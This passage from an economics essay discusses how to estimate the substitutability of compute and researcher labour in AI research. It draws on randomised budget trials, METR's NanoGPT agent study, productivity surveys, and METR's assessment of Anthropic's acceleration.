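| 2 times | 0.07 | 6,600 | 1,650 |
| 4 times | 0.27 | 430 | 110 |
| 10 times | 0.70 | 65 | 16 |

Doubling compute is far too small a change for estimating σ, but the lab can create much larger differences by cutting some teams' compute budgets and raising others', without buying ten times as many chips. It can also reduce s by comparing each team with its own earlier progress. Finding out whether compute helps at all is far easier than estimating σ. With s = 0.5, about 57 teams would be enough to detect the average effect of doubling compute.

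Ho and Whitfill proposed a simpler trial, in which a lab randomly assigns compute budgets to researchers and measures how much each one innovates. Two budget levels are enough to estimate the elasticity to compute at the current mix, but they provide almost no information about σ. Three widely spaced levels can provide more. If σ is 1, the second tenfold increase in compute raises the logarithm of progress by as much as the first. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the second increase adds only a seventh as much. The test works for any λ and doesn't require changes in staffing.

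### AI agents as research teams

Cunningham and colleagues suggest experimenting on AI agents instead of people. A lab can start hundreds of identical agents on the same problem, give each random budgets for thinking and for experiments, and erase what they have learned before the next run. If each budget is either $500 or $2,000, the average run costs $2,500, and the 110 to 430 runs in the fourfold row of the table would cost roughly $270,000 to $1.1 million. Some agents would find nothing, and since zero has no logarithm, the economist would have to average the gains within each group before taking logs. The resulting σ would describe substitution between AI labour and experiments, which is arguably what a forecast of automated research needs.

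In a July 2026 study of NanoGPT, METR defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

For the human side of the comparison, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. It also had a language model use the code and discussions to estimate the hours spent on every record, then scaled those estimates up by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' figures. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and most of the time they spent discussing ideas.

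METR then had six models work on the record-holding code from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each run could use 32 Nvidia H100 chips and cost up to $10,000 over five days. METR re-tested the agents' solutions because the best score in a long run is often due to luck.

The gains of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on re-testing. Newer models kept improving, but roughly in line with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget bought a similar gain and the return on an extra dollar fell by half. Claude Opus 4.8 finished about 1.5% ahead and GPT-5.5 about 1%. For $10,000, people would have gained about 4% at METR's estimated rate. The expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, which are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the project.

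The horizon depends heavily on the human benchmark. For Opus 4.8, it is $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000. The project's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5 was worth adopting, and described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run has little left to find. On this evidence, a lab should spend a modest amount on agents working alone and any further money on people. But METR did not test people working with agents, who might do better than either alone, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

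Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this to its set-up, which gave the agents constant access to all the chips. In an earlier version with a quarter as many chips, the agents had to wait longer between experiments and seemed to METR slightly less ambitious. That is the right comparison for estimating σ, but METR made it informally and without randomisation.

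The human records also provide evidence about φ. The cost of a 1% improvement stayed roughly constant as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies that φ is close to 1 in the idea production function. The contributors explained this by saying that good ideas were getting scarcer but their own tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. The records also cover only one doubling of efficiency, which is little evidence for estimating an exponent that determines whether progress explodes.

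### Asking managers

The easiest version of the two-by-two trial is a questionnaire. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The online critic of Whitfill and Wu in effect gave two of these answers for Anthropic, estimating that doubling researchers would multiply progress by 1.5 and doubling chips would multiply it by 1.18. The missing answer, for doubling both, determines σ, which would be 1 if progress were multiplied by 1.77 and 0.46 if it were multiplied by 2. Few managers could tell those two outcomes apart, and most would answer in round numbers.

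It is better to ask about trade-offs, as Bertolotti and colleagues did with professors. A professor's answers about funding and administrative work show how much an extra dollar of funding is worth compared with an extra hour for research. In the CES function, the number of chips that would make up for losing one researcher is proportional to (K/L)^(1/σ). Suppose a manager says 100 chips at the team's current ratio of chips to researchers. For a team with four times as many chips per researcher, the same manager should say 1,600 if σ is 0.5, 400 if σ is 1, and 200 if σ is 2. These answers differ enough that some rounding would not hide the differences.

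Still, this method estimates what managers believe σ to be. They have experience with today's mix of compute and staff, but may be guessing about an unfamiliar one. Their answers may also reflect a desire for the status that a larger team brings. A lab could test its managers by asking them to predict the results of a small randomised trial before it starts. If they predicted the average effects of compute and staff well, their views on σ would deserve more weight.

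### Self-reported productivity

Most surveys at AI companies have been about how much AI helps, which concerns B_L, the usefulness of each researcher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how AI changed the value of their work, the medians for three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

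METR expected this gap because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly benefit. The gain in value is therefore closer to the right input for the production function. If labour has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas function, a twofold gain in value raises research effort by 26%. Mistaking a threefold gain in speed for a gain in value would give 44%.

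Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

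METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual workers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, recommends choosing employees who understand the different meanings of "uplift" and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't typical. Anthropic's early surveys met neither standard. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

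Records of output avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analysed the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day and concluded that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. He assumed that a line of code was as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling and conclusion.

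### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure acceleration across all of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work began on 12 August, lasted just over eleven weeks and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

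METR compared the pace of progress before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia puts the trend at about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after. The ratio is 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

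A before-and-after comparison has no control group. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, but the other developers also use AI in their research, so comparing Anthropic with them can't show how fast it would have progressed without AI. METR said the ratio may have fallen because Anthropic was catching up after trailing its rivals in 2025, or because the other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

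METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and thought that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Growth in research compute, K, could still have contributed, and Tadepalli objects that accounting for it cuts AI's share to below half.

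The growth of K also matters for σ. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that if capabilities improve twice as fast without extra growth in training compute, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. With a Cobb-Douglas function and equal weights, researchers' labour must be 4 to 9 times as productive. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

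Those figures assume that σ is 1. The table shows the labour needed to raise research effort 2.5-fold at other values of σ, with equal weights and research compute no higher than its old trend.

| σ | Increase in effective labour needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7-fold |
| 1 | 6.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 11.5-fold |
| 0.5 | no amount is enough |

If METR and Cotra are right, values of σ around 0.5 are hard to defend unless compute has a smaller weight. But if Anthropic's research compute also rose 2.5-fold above its trend, a 2.5-fold increase in labour would be enough for any σ, and the acceleration would be no evidence about substitution. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally told METR that internal models had made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to the figure for σ = 0.7, but the match is very weak evidence because people estimate such gains so badly.

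Davidson (2026) draws a similarly limited conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that the acceleration is evidence against the most extreme compute bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace, but a twofold acceleration is too small to test that. It also doesn't show what would happen if training runs stopped growing.

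METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no clear one in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis. According to Globaia, METR had also planned to examine how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety research and how much to capabilities, but Anthropic cancelled that part before METR reached any conclusions.

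### From a trial to a frontier lab

NanoGPT shows how different a small task can be from frontier research. The two contributors METR interviewed had produced 25 records between them. At an average of 24 hours per record, their combined labour was worth about $90,000, while each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. Compute therefore made up about 7% of the cost, compared with more than 70% at MiniMax and Z.ai. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," which is plausible because a training run takes under two minutes. Testing a new method for a frontier model may cost millions of dollars. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking whether innovations work at that scale would take a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

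Short trials also treat compute and staff unequally, because a team can use extra chips within days but new colleagues need training. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the project, and about 10 minutes on the latest. A six-week trial with newly hired staff would mostly measure that learning. A longer trial would give a better estimate of σ with today's methods, but not of the long-run response after a lab has redesigned its research around a new mix of compute and staff.

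Spillovers between teams can also shrink the measured effect. In the example above, doubling compute raised a team's gain from 10% to 14%. If the winning teams share what they learn and lift the other teams' gain to 11%, the measured effect falls from 1.4-fold to 1.27-fold. The lab can limit this by assigning budgets to whole departments whose work rarely overlaps, but it then has far fewer units to compare. Taking the extra chips from the losing teams can also distort the estimate. If half the teams get 50% more compute and the other half get 50% less, the winners have three times as much as the losers, and an analyst who recorded only the 50% increase would overstate its effect.

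Even a perfect trial on separate teams would miss the duplication that appears when a whole lab doubles in size, because the lab's other teams stay the same. The λ of 0.85 in the example covers crowding within a team, and λ for the whole lab is probably lower.

The data from any such trial would belong to the lab. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. A lab could publish the results of a two-by-two trial at less risk, because estimating σ requires only the relative progress of the four groups and the number of teams in each, so the lab would not have to reveal the methods the teams discovered.
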